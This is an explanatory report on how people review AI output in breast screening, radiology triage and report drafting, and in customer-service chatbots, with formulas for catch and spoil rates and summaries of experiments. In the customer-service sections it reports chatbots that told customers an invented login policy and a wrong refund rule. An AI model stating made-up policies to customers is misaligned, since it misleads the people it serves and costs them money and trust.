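# Human Review of AI Errors in Radiology and Customer Service

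## What the systems do and why people check them

Hospitals and customer service departments both depend on human review, in which a person sees a computer model's output and can change it. In radiology, software analyses an X-ray or a scan, and a radiologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from such images, decides what goes into the patient's record. In customer service, a chatbot handles routine questions and passes some conversations to a service worker, a member of the support staff. Escalation means passing a case or conversation from a model to a person for a decision. The reviewer is the radiologist or service worker who checks the model's output or takes over from it.

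Organisations keep a person involved because models fail in ways that are hard to predict. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI systems as "jagged" because the leading ones could answer expert-level mathematics questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Radiology software has a narrower job, but the professional advice about it is just as cautious. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Society of Breast Imaging, treats every commercial tool as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report.

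### What an image-reading model produces

An image-reading model learns from past examinations with known outcomes. Vara, a German company, trained and validated its software on more than two million mammograms (X-rays of the breast), with the correct answers taken from radiologists' reports, biopsies and later screening rounds. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied the software at 12 German screening sites. The software scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).

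The software compares each examination's score with two cut-offs. It tags the examination "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if the score is below one cut-off, and it can trigger an alert if the score is above the other. Vara's cut-offs are based on older German screening data and are meant to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger alerts on about 1.5%. The remaining 38% or so carry no mark.

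Developers have to choose the alert threshold because the images don't determine it. Lowering it makes the software flag more cancers but also more healthy women, and raising it reduces both. A flag therefore depends on how many false alarms the developers consider tolerable as well as on the model's computation. Flags also discard information, because an examination that scores just under the threshold looks the same on the radiologist's screen as one from the middle of the range.

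Many products also outline the suspicious area and print a score beside it. Schiaffino and colleagues reproduce two examples from a test with 14 radiologists. In the first, a 71-year-old woman had an invasive cancer. Four radiologists would have sent her for more tests when they read the images unaided, and 11 would have done so with the software's help. The other three passed over the cancer even though the software had outlined it. In the second, a 62-year-old woman had no cancer, and the number who would have sent her for more tests fell from 12 to seven with the software's help. These examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often such help works.

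Newer models write prose. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a model that drafts reports on plain X-rays at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in Illinois. One part of the model converts the images into numerical features. A small language model then generates text from those features, the reason for the examination and a few other details, including the signing radiologist's name. The draft takes a median of three seconds and appears in the radiologist's reporting template. The radiologist then checks and edits it, much as a senior doctor corrects a trainee's report. Insertions, deletions and substitutions came to a median of 31% of the draft's word count for chest X-rays and 63% for other body parts, though some of these changes were presumably stylistic.

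Not all such products are in routine use. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, states in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its drafting software is for investigational use only and has no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### How breast screening counts errors

Some of the clearest figures on image-reading models come from breast screening, because programmes examine many women without symptoms and then record who turns out to have cancer. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds the images suspicious, a consensus conference of both readers and at least one head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound.

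In Eisemann and colleagues' study, about 1,180 of every 10,000 women had their images discussed at a consensus conference, 419 came back for tests, 104 had a biopsy and 62 were diagnosed with breast cancer.

Screening still does not detect every cancer. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. Radiologists can see some of these cancers when they go back to the earlier images, but others were invisible at the time or had not yet grown. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected about 70 to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, with two readers on every examination.

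Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose examination the readers call positive. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose examination they call negative. Both describe the reading, whether by a radiologist or a model. Prevalence is the share of all screened women who have cancer, so it describes the population.

The table applies the results of MASAI to a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer (a prevalence of 0.6%). MASAI was a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 participants, in which software sorted examinations into single or double reading and marked suspicious findings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8% for standard double reading and 80.5% for AI-supported reading, with a specificity of 98.5% in both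 groups.

| Of 10,000 screened women | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, recalled | 44 | 48 |
| Cancer, not recalled | 16 | 12 |
| No cancer, recalled | 149 | 149 |
| No cancer, not recalled | 9,791 | 9,791 |

Even with a specificity of 98.5%, healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about three to one among those recalled for tests in either column. This is because cancer is rare in the screened group, so 1.5% of the 9,940 healthy women is a larger number than 74% of the 60 women with cancer. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, since a model that labelled every woman healthy would be right 99.4% of the time and find no cancer. The table's totals of 193 and 197 recalled women are close to what happened in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives recall rates of 2.0% and 2.2% from the trial's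 interim analysis.

The sensitivity figures depend on interval cancers, which the trial team counted as misses. Excluding these cancers can make a model look much better than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports on a model that scores examinations up to 10. The model's newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of interval cancers. A threshold of 10 would have flagged most of the cancers radiologists had already found, but fewer than half of those they had missed.

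Outside screening, the disease can be even rarer. Huang and colleagues also used their model's drafts to flag unexpected collapsed lungs needing a doctor's attention. Among 97,651 X-rays, the system flagged 24 of the 33 such cases, a sensitivity of 72.7%, with a specificity of 99.9%. The drafts for the other nine stated that there was no significant collapse. The drafts were checked against the radiologists' final reports, so a collapsed lung that both the radiologist and the model missed would not count as an error.

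### What a support chatbot does

A support chatbot answers customers' questions without an employee writing a reply to each one. Older chatbots match the question to a stored reply, and a wrong answer usually means a bad match or an error in the stored text. A chatbot built on a language model writes a new reply each time. The model generates the text piece by piece, at each step choosing a likely continuation of the conversation and of any company documents the developers have supplied. It generates a reply whether or not the company has a rule on the subject. If the documents leave a gap, or the text departs from them, the reply can state a made-up policy as confidently as a real one, and the customer cannot tell the two apart by the wording.

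In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, kept getting logged out when they switched between devices, and some wrote to customer support. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that an email signed "Sam" blamed a new login policy. No such policy existed, and Sam was a bot. The technology news site eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature", which might pass for a real security rule. Users were already reporting that they had cancelled their subscriptions when a cofounder, Michael Truell, admitted on Reddit that the answer was wrong and said the company was investigating a bug.

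A chatbot may misstate a real policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot on the airline's website indicated to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. The airline's web page ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is evidence about wrong answers in general and not about language models.

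Some systems, called AI agents, not only write to the customer but also send commands to the company's software to look up an order, change an address or pay a refund. If a bot that only answers questions misstates a refund rule, a second message can correct it, provided the customer has not yet relied on the first. Once an agent has paid a refund in error, the company has to ask for the money back. Goldman mentions a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return.

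The reviewer's role also changes when software deals with customers directly. At Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site in China, an AI assistant at first drafted messages that service workers could send to customers. In May 2024, according to Tuck's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from Dartmouth College's business school, the site introduced an AI agent that writes to customers itself while service workers monitor the chats. Workers monitoring the agent can't stop a bad message before it reaches the customer, as they could with the assistant's drafts.

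### The four conditions

The usual argument for human review is short. The model will sometimes be wrong, a person is checking, and so the person will put the error right. The conclusion follows only if four conditions hold:

1. **The error reaches a person.** A radiologist who skips the examinations tagged "normal" cannot find a cancer among them, and a service worker cannot correct a chat that nobody but the customer has seen.
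2. **The person notices it.** Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or its silence, against evidence the person could have used, works against this.
3. **The person overrules the model.** A reviewer may suspect an error and still let it stand, out of self-doubt, lack of authority or lack of time.
4. **The correction is right and comes in time.** A reviewer can swap one wrong answer for another, or turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which is why a catch rate (the share of errors put before reviewers that they correct) needs a spoil rate (the share of correct outputs that they make wrong) beside it.

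Each condition applies only to the errors that met the previous one, so the success rates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of errors reach a person, who notices 90% of those, overrules the model on 90% of the ones noticed, and gets 90% of those corrections right and on time. The process then corrects about 66% of all errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and leaves about a third uncorrected, even though each step succeeds 90% of the time.

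Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which raters judged that findings were missing in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. Checking can still help when the radiologist and the model miss different findings, but not when both miss the same one.

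Moffatt's dealings with Air Canada show how the argument can fail even when customers can reach staff. On the day of the chatbot's answer, Moffatt also phoned the airline to ask how large the discount would be. The tribunal saw no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after travel, so the chatbot's error may never have come up. About twelve weeks later, Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the answer, and within three days a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused the refund. A year later, the tribunal ordered it to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

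### Time to put an error right

Radiology and customer service differ most in what happens before an error is corrected. In radiology, scans wait to be interpreted. For outpatients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, the average wait between a scan and its interpretation grew from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that the wait rose a further 27% in 2024.

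Waiting can harm the patient. In Huang and colleagues' study, the software's flag for a collapsed lung was ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists alerted the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. But the software's label doesn't change the image, so a radiologist can look again, compare it with an older one or ask a colleague. A doubtful mammogram can go to a consensus conference before the woman gets a result.

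A customer reacts to the error as it happens. Moffatt booked the first flight the day the chatbot answered, and users of Cursor cancelled their subscriptions. A service worker who steps in then has to solve the original problem and handle the consequences of the wrong answer, which may include a customer who no longer wants to deal with the company.

According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), most earlier research on people supervising AI dealt with settings such as medical imaging and warehouses. The paper reports a randomised experiment at Taobao with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck that a person is needed to rescue a failed chat, but the rescue may not work at all once the customer feels strongly negative about the chat.

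## What it means to catch an error

A reviewer catches an error when the model's answer is wrong and the reviewer's final answer is right. The catch rate therefore combines the last three of the four conditions (noticing, overruling and correcting in time). The reach rate measures the first condition separately, as the share of the model's errors that the organisation sends to a reviewer.

### The final error rate

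Call the model's error rate e, the reach rate r and the catch rate c. Reviewers correct a share rc of the model's errors, so e(1 − rc) of all cases stay wrong. The organisation can't tell in advance which outputs are wrong, so it also sends reviewers a share f of the correct ones. If the spoil rate is s, reviewers turn (1 − e)fs of all cases from right to wrong. Adding the two gives:

Final error rate = e(1 − rc) + (1 − e)fs

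Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and makes 500 errors (e = 5%). Reviewers see 300 of the errors (r = 60%) and correct 150 (c = 50%). They also see 1,900 of the 9,500 correct outputs (f = 20%) and make 57 of them wrong (s = 3%). That leaves 407 errors (500 − 150 + 57), a final error rate of 4.07%.

These reviewers fix half of the errors they see, but the total number of errors falls by less than a fifth. Most of the remaining errors are the 200 that no reviewer sees and the 150 that reviewers see and let through. The reviewers open 2,200 cases and change 207 answers, more than a quarter of which were right to begin with.

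### When review adds errors

Review does more harm than good when reviewers spoil more answers than they correct, which happens when (1 − e)fs is larger than erc. The table changes one number at a time and holds the other four fixed.

| Change to the example | Model's errors | Corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 150 | 57 | 407 |
| Model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% | 100 | 30 | 59 | 129 |
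| Reach rate falls from 60% to 20% | 500 | 50 | 57 | 507 |
| Catch rate falls from 50% to 15% | 500 | 45 | 57 | 512 |
| Share of correct outputs reviewed rises from 20% to 60% | 500 | 150 | 171 | 521 |
| Spoil rate rises from 3% to 10% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |

All five changes leave more errors than the model made by itself. Raising the spoil rate to about 8% is enough to do this, because reviewers see more than six correct outputs for every wrong one. The least obvious change is improving the model, which gives reviewers fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct answers to spoil. So review does harm once the model's error rate drops below about 2%. A company that upgrades its chatbot without changing its review process could find that review now adds errors.

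Lowering the threshold for sending a case to a person raises the reach rate, but it also sends more correct outputs to review. If reviewers in the example saw every case and kept the same catch and spoil rates, they would correct 250 errors and make 285 new ones, leaving 535 errors in total.

The formula uses only the product of the reach and catch rates, so halving either one has the same effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports much the same result from a simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In the simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors. When either rate was cut to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target, compared with 21 when either was raised to 100%. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised these counts to 24 or 25 at 60% and 27 at 100%,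 because staff could then find errors that the AI had not flagged.

The catch and spoil rates are also linked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that separate faulty outputs from sound ones. A more suspicious reviewer will usually question more outputs of both kinds. Raising the catch rate without raising the spoil rate requires better cues or more skill in reading them.

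Researchers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some, because they then know which outputs are wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. About a quarter of the ratings (312 of 1,272) were planted errors. If the experts had changed every output they disagreed with, and corrected every planted error they changed, they would have fixed about 137 errors and spoiled 96 correct outputs. At the same rates of disagreement, but with errors in only 5% of outputs, they would fix 220 errors in 10,000 outputs and spoil 950 correct ones. These figures are not forecasts, because people don't act on every doubt, but a reviewer who fixes more outputs than they spoil in a test with many errors could spoil more than they fix where errors are rare.

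### Three comparisons

Studies of people working with AI often report that the combination "improved performance", which can mean three things. Comparing the combination with the same kind of person working alone measures whether the model helps the person. Comparing it with the model alone measures whether the person improves on the model's output, which is the purpose of review. The strictest comparison is with whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls a gain over the person alone "human augmentation" and a gain over both "human-AI synergy".

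They illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design and a model of the same accuracy for several tasks. Two of them had these results:

| Share of answers correct | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, participants who accepted every answer from the model would have got 73 right. The actual participants got 69, so they must have changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For instance, they might have corrected 5 of the model's 27 errors, a catch rate of 19%, and changed 9 of its 73 correct answers to wrong ones. They would still have finished 14 points ahead of people working without the model, because they started from much better answers. If they had caught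 no errors but left every correct answer alone, they would have finished 18 points ahead.

In the bird experiment, participants corrected 17 more answers than they changed from right to wrong, so they must have caught at least 17 of the model's 27 errors, or 63%. Both experiments found augmentation, but only the second is evidence of effective review.

A strong model doesn't guarantee even the easier kind of gain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it left most of its advantage unused. That fits under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a model's correct output, although the scores alone can't establish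 the cause.

The right comparison depends on the decision being made. If a hospital will not let a model diagnose patients by itself, it needs to know whether its radiologists do better with the model than without it. A company deciding whether to add reviewers to a chatbot that already works alone needs to know whether the chatbot and reviewers together do better than the chatbot alone.

### What the experiments found on average

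A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. Each effect size was measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people working with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the model working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's input, so the results are relevant to human review.

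The average combines two kinds of task whose results differed significantly. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where participants produced open-ended content, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero. Recalling a woman after a mammogram is a decision task, while editing a draft report or a reply to a customer is closer to a creation task.

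Relative skill made a larger difference. When the person was better than the model at the task, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. If so, reviewers become less useful as the model surpasses them.

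The results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks may not resemble those in working systems. Many experiments also measured average accuracy, which gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary recall. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including a person in radiology may be worthwhile even when the model is more accurate, if the person prevents rare but very serious errors. The error formula has the same limitation unless it weights each kind of error separately.

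Later work has questioned how far the negative average applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave participants no chance to learn when they could rely on the model. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions where participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants received the model's explanations without this feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero.

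None of these studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that some experiments don't give even an ideally rational participant enough information to identify the right answer. These objections weaken any claim that people are inherently bad at using AI advice, but they are less reassuring about workplaces where feedback is slow. A radiologist, for example, may not learn of a missed cancer until long after the examination.

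Newer models have not removed the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never tested the model alone and so provide no evidence of whether the person improved on it. The estimates are provisional because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

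*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they describe the evidence as preliminary (*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*).

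### What the reviewer would have found alone

A catch rate of 50% can mean that the model's output helped the reviewer or misled them. Suppose a radiologist corrects 50 of a model's 100 errors. If the radiologist would have read only 30 of those 100 cases correctly without the model, seeing its output led to 20 more correct readings, perhaps by prompting a closer look. If the radiologist would have read 80 correctly, the model's wrong answers led to 30 more misreadings. The catch rate should therefore be compared with the share of the same cases that the same person would have got right unaided.

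One way to measure over-reliance is to record the person's answer before and after they see the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct first answer for the model's wrong one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) contrasts this approach with an older convention that counts every acceptance of wrong advice. If the radiologist in the example started with 80 correct readings out of 100 and ended with 50, the older method would count 50 cases of over-reliance and the newer one 30. In the other 20, the radiologist had already made the same mistake as the model, so their agreement doesn't show that they followed it.

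Asking reviewers for an answer before they see the AI output also changes how they work. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI output together than when they made their own judgement first. A baseline measured with the two-step procedure may therefore not apply to a hospital where the software's marks are on the screen from the start.

Knowing what people find without the model also matters because people and models often fail on different cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of several people and several AI systems did best in a study of written case descriptions because the people and the AI systems made systematically different errors. Combining separate judgements preserves those differences, but some may be lost if a reviewer reads the model's answer first.

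### Counting over-reliance in default judgments

Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by giving the same cases to separate groups. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues did this with debt collection cases in Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Court staff are supposed to check that the creditor's paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers built a language model assistant that marks each of seven requirements as satisfied or not and cites passages from the case file.

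Sixty-six law students received training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Law student annotators had already labelled the cases, making three independent judgements on each, and the majority judgement became the label. Across 204 case reviews in each condition, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time.

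Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance using only the assistant's wrong recommendations. They counted a case when an aided student followed the wrong recommendation and an unaided student got the same requirement right. They excluded cases where both students were wrong, because the aided student might have made the mistake anyway. They found a few cases of over-reliance for most requirements, although aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Because the method compares different students, a single case may reflect a weaker aided student rather than the assistant's influence. Random assignment evens out differences between students only over many cases, and the assistant made few mistakes on each requirement.

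The accuracy figures also give a rough estimate of the spoil rate. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant was wrong about 7.3% of the time and the aided students about 6.3%. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, the mistakes they let through account for less than 3.7 points of their own error rate. The other 2.6 points or more must come from correct recommendations they overturned, which implies a spoil rate of nearly 3%. Although the students caught most of the assistant's errors, they were only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant.

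The students' unaided performance may also be a poor guide to what court staff would find. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four minutes. Without the assistant, students rejected 8 of the 11 reviewed cases with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects of that kind.

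## How AI findings reach a radiologist

A catch rate measures how often radiologists catch a model's errors once the scans are on their screens. Where the hospital puts the software in its workflow affects when a scan gets there, what appears beside it and how many people look at it. Some products only change the order in which radiologists read scans, while others mark the images, act as a second reader or draft the report.

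### Reordering the worklist

Radiologists usually read scans in order of arrival, apart from emergencies. Triage software analyses each new scan for an urgent condition, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves any scan it flags to the front of the worklist. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification* for this software rules out any information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". The radiologist therefore knows that the software has flagged a scan but doesn't see where it found the suspected bleed.

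The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites an AI deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 to 19 minutes.

Reordering the worklist helps less when the software misses a bleed. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports 11 missed bleeds on CT scans of patients with head injuries. One was a very small bleed in an 83-year-old who had had a minor fall. In a reordered worklist, that scan would wait behind every flagged one. A radiologist would still have the same chance of seeing the bleed, but would read the scan later. This patient spent four days under observation and needed no operation, so a delay might have done little harm, but it could do more harm to a patient with a larger bleed.

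The same tool raised 46 false alarms, 16 of them because of calcium deposits in the head. Such a scan would go to the front of the worklist, where the radiologist could recognise the calcium and report that there is no bleed. That would correct the error, but other patients would have waited longer.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, show how to calculate these waits with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. If scans arrive at random and reading times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait in order of arrival is:

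Average wait = T × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here T is the average reading time and ρ is the share of time the radiologist is busy. In *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues give the example of one radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. The average wait is then 40 minutes (10 × 0.8 / 0.2).

In their example, 10% of patients have the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. It therefore flags 19.4% of scans, and slightly more than half of those are false alarms. If the radiologist interrupts other work to read flagged scans, those scans wait only for other flagged scans. Flagged scans take up 15.5% of the radiologist's time (0.8 × 0.194), so the formula gives them an average wait of about two minutes. Reordering doesn't make the radiologist faster, so the average wait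 over all scans is still 40 minutes, and unflagged scans wait about 49 minutes on average.

Out of 1,000 patients, the 95 whose disease the software detects wait about 38 minutes less than they would without it, and the five whose disease it misses wait about nine minutes more. The added delay for missed patients grows as the department gets busier. If the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 190 minutes without the software, and patients whose disease it misses wait about 235 minutes.

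Patients can also lose time when the software makes no mistake. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated a worklist in which software flagged blocked brain arteries but not subdural bleeds, which collect between the brain and the skull. At the threshold that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, those with subdural bleeds waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. With a threshold that allowed more false alarms, their delay grew to about 50 minutes. Adding software for a second condition helps the patients who have it but moves everyone else further back in the worklist.

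Even a normal scan can need a quick reading. The American College of Radiology's *Prioritization of Exams* points out that emergency departments rely on fast negative results to move patients through. It proposes placing some normal scans among the urgent ones.

### Marks during reading

Detection software outlines or highlights suspicious areas, and the radiologist sees these marks while reading the scan. The radiologist is supposed to examine the whole image and then decide which marks to accept. For example, the FDA document for the chest X-ray product DeepTek CXR Analyzer, reproduced by Innolitics, tells radiologists to review the marked images alongside the originals and not to use the software's output as their primary interpretation.

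If the software misses a cancer, the radiologist has to find the tumour without a mark on the image. In a programme with double reading, a second radiologist may find it. If neither does, the programme does not call the woman back for further tests, and the cancer may go undetected until she develops symptoms or returns for her next examination.

A false alarm is easier to trace because the AI outlines the harmless tissue it has flagged. The radiologist can dismiss the finding straight away. If the radiologist doesn't, a consensus conference can still decide against recalling the woman. If she is recalled, further tests can show that she is healthy, but she will have gone through the tests and the worry.

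Checking a wrong output takes time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection* describes a study of brain scans in which the median reading time was 1 minute 14 seconds longer when the software falsely reported a bleed and 1 minute 5 seconds longer when it missed one.

### An alert after a normal reading

Software can also hold back its finding until the radiologist has reached a decision. With the Vara software that Eisemann and colleagues studied in Germany, the radiologist first reads the mammogram without marks. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls the mammogram normal and the software's score is above the alert threshold. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert, which outlines the suspicious area.

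Assessing the case before seeing the AI's alert gives the radiologist an independent opinion to weigh against a false alarm. If the radiologist accepts the false alarm anyway, the case goes to the consensus conference, which can still reject it before anyone contacts the woman. This order also provides the radiologist's answers from before and after the alert, which are needed to measure over-reliance on alerts.

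A cancer that the software misses triggers no alert. If the first radiologist also calls the examination normal, only the second radiologist can still catch it. In the German study, each radiologist chose whether to use the software, and those who didn't could not see its results. The second reading was therefore independent of the software only if that radiologist had chosen to work without it.

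The software can slightly influence the first reading too. A radiologist may see Vara's "normal" tag in the worklist before opening the images, and an exam with a cancer that the software missed can carry that tag.

### AI as one of two readers

A screening programme could replace one of the two radiologists in double reading with software. The radiologist and the software read the mammogram separately. The woman gets a normal result if both find nothing, and another radiologist or a consensus conference settles any disagreement.

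If the software misses a cancer on a mammogram but the radiologist sees it, their results differ and the case goes to another person, who can confirm the suspicion or wrongly dismiss it. If the radiologist misses the cancer too, the process ends after only one person has looked at the images, instead of two. If the software raises a false alarm on a mammogram that the radiologist calls normal, the case also goes to another person, who decides whether to recall the woman.

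Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, used data from a screening programme in Istanbul to simulate replacing the second radiologist with software. The simulation included 18,421 mammograms, 105 of them from women with cancer. Using software as the second reader halved radiologists' readings from 36,842 to 18,421 and raised the number of cancers found from 68 to 84.

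The estimated saving is probably too high, because 18,421 readings is exactly one per mammogram and leaves none for settling disagreements. The software wrongly flagged about 7% of mammograms without cancer, which would be about 1,300 in the simulated programme. A second person would have to look at most of these, since the first radiologist would presumably have called them normal. The simulation also can't establish whether the second person would agree with the software when it was right.

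### A score that decides between one reader and two

Software can instead score every mammogram first, and the score determines how many radiologists read it. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) describes how one program, Transpara, scores screening examinations. The program looks for suspicious masses and calcium deposits, classifies each one, and combines the results into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. Its developers set the scale so that each score covers about a tenth of screening examinations. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is among the most suspicious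 tenth, not that the woman probably has cancer. If two radiologists read each examination in that tenth and one reads each of the others, they make about 110 readings per 100 examinations, instead of the 200 needed when two radiologists read every examination.

Lång and colleagues ran an early version of the software on 9,581 examinations that two radiologists had already read. Of the 68 cancers the radiologists had found, seven scored 5 or lower. One of these, a 7 mm tumour with a spiky outline, scored 3. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would read that mammogram. One reader might well be enough, since a panel of three radiologists judged six of the seven cancers clearly visible. But the panel knew that each woman had cancer, and a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully. Lång and colleagues expect that knowing the score would influence radiologists.

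In this arrangement, a false alarm gets more attention than a missed cancer. If the software gives a healthy woman's mammogram a score of 10, two radiologists read it, and either can question the score. If both call the mammogram normal, the error results in one extra reading.

### A draft for the radiologist to sign

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) tests a system at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that reorders the chest X-ray worklist and helps write the reports. The software looks for ten kinds of finding. When the radiologist opens an X-ray, each suggested finding appears as a tag with a probability and a coloured map of the suspicious area. The radiologist agrees or disagrees with each tag, and the software puts the accepted findings into a report template. The radiologist can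 then add free text before finalising the report.

The radiologist can remove a false alarm just by disagreeing with the AI's tag. Correcting a finding the AI missed takes more initiative, because the radiologist has to notice it on the X-ray and type it in. The radiologist has to make both kinds of correction before finalising the report, which the patient's doctor will act on.

Radiologists removed at least one suggested finding from 492 of the 1,054 reports but added findings to only 33. The software may have flagged too many findings and missed few, or radiologists may have checked its suggestions more carefully than they searched for omissions. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody independently established which findings were present.

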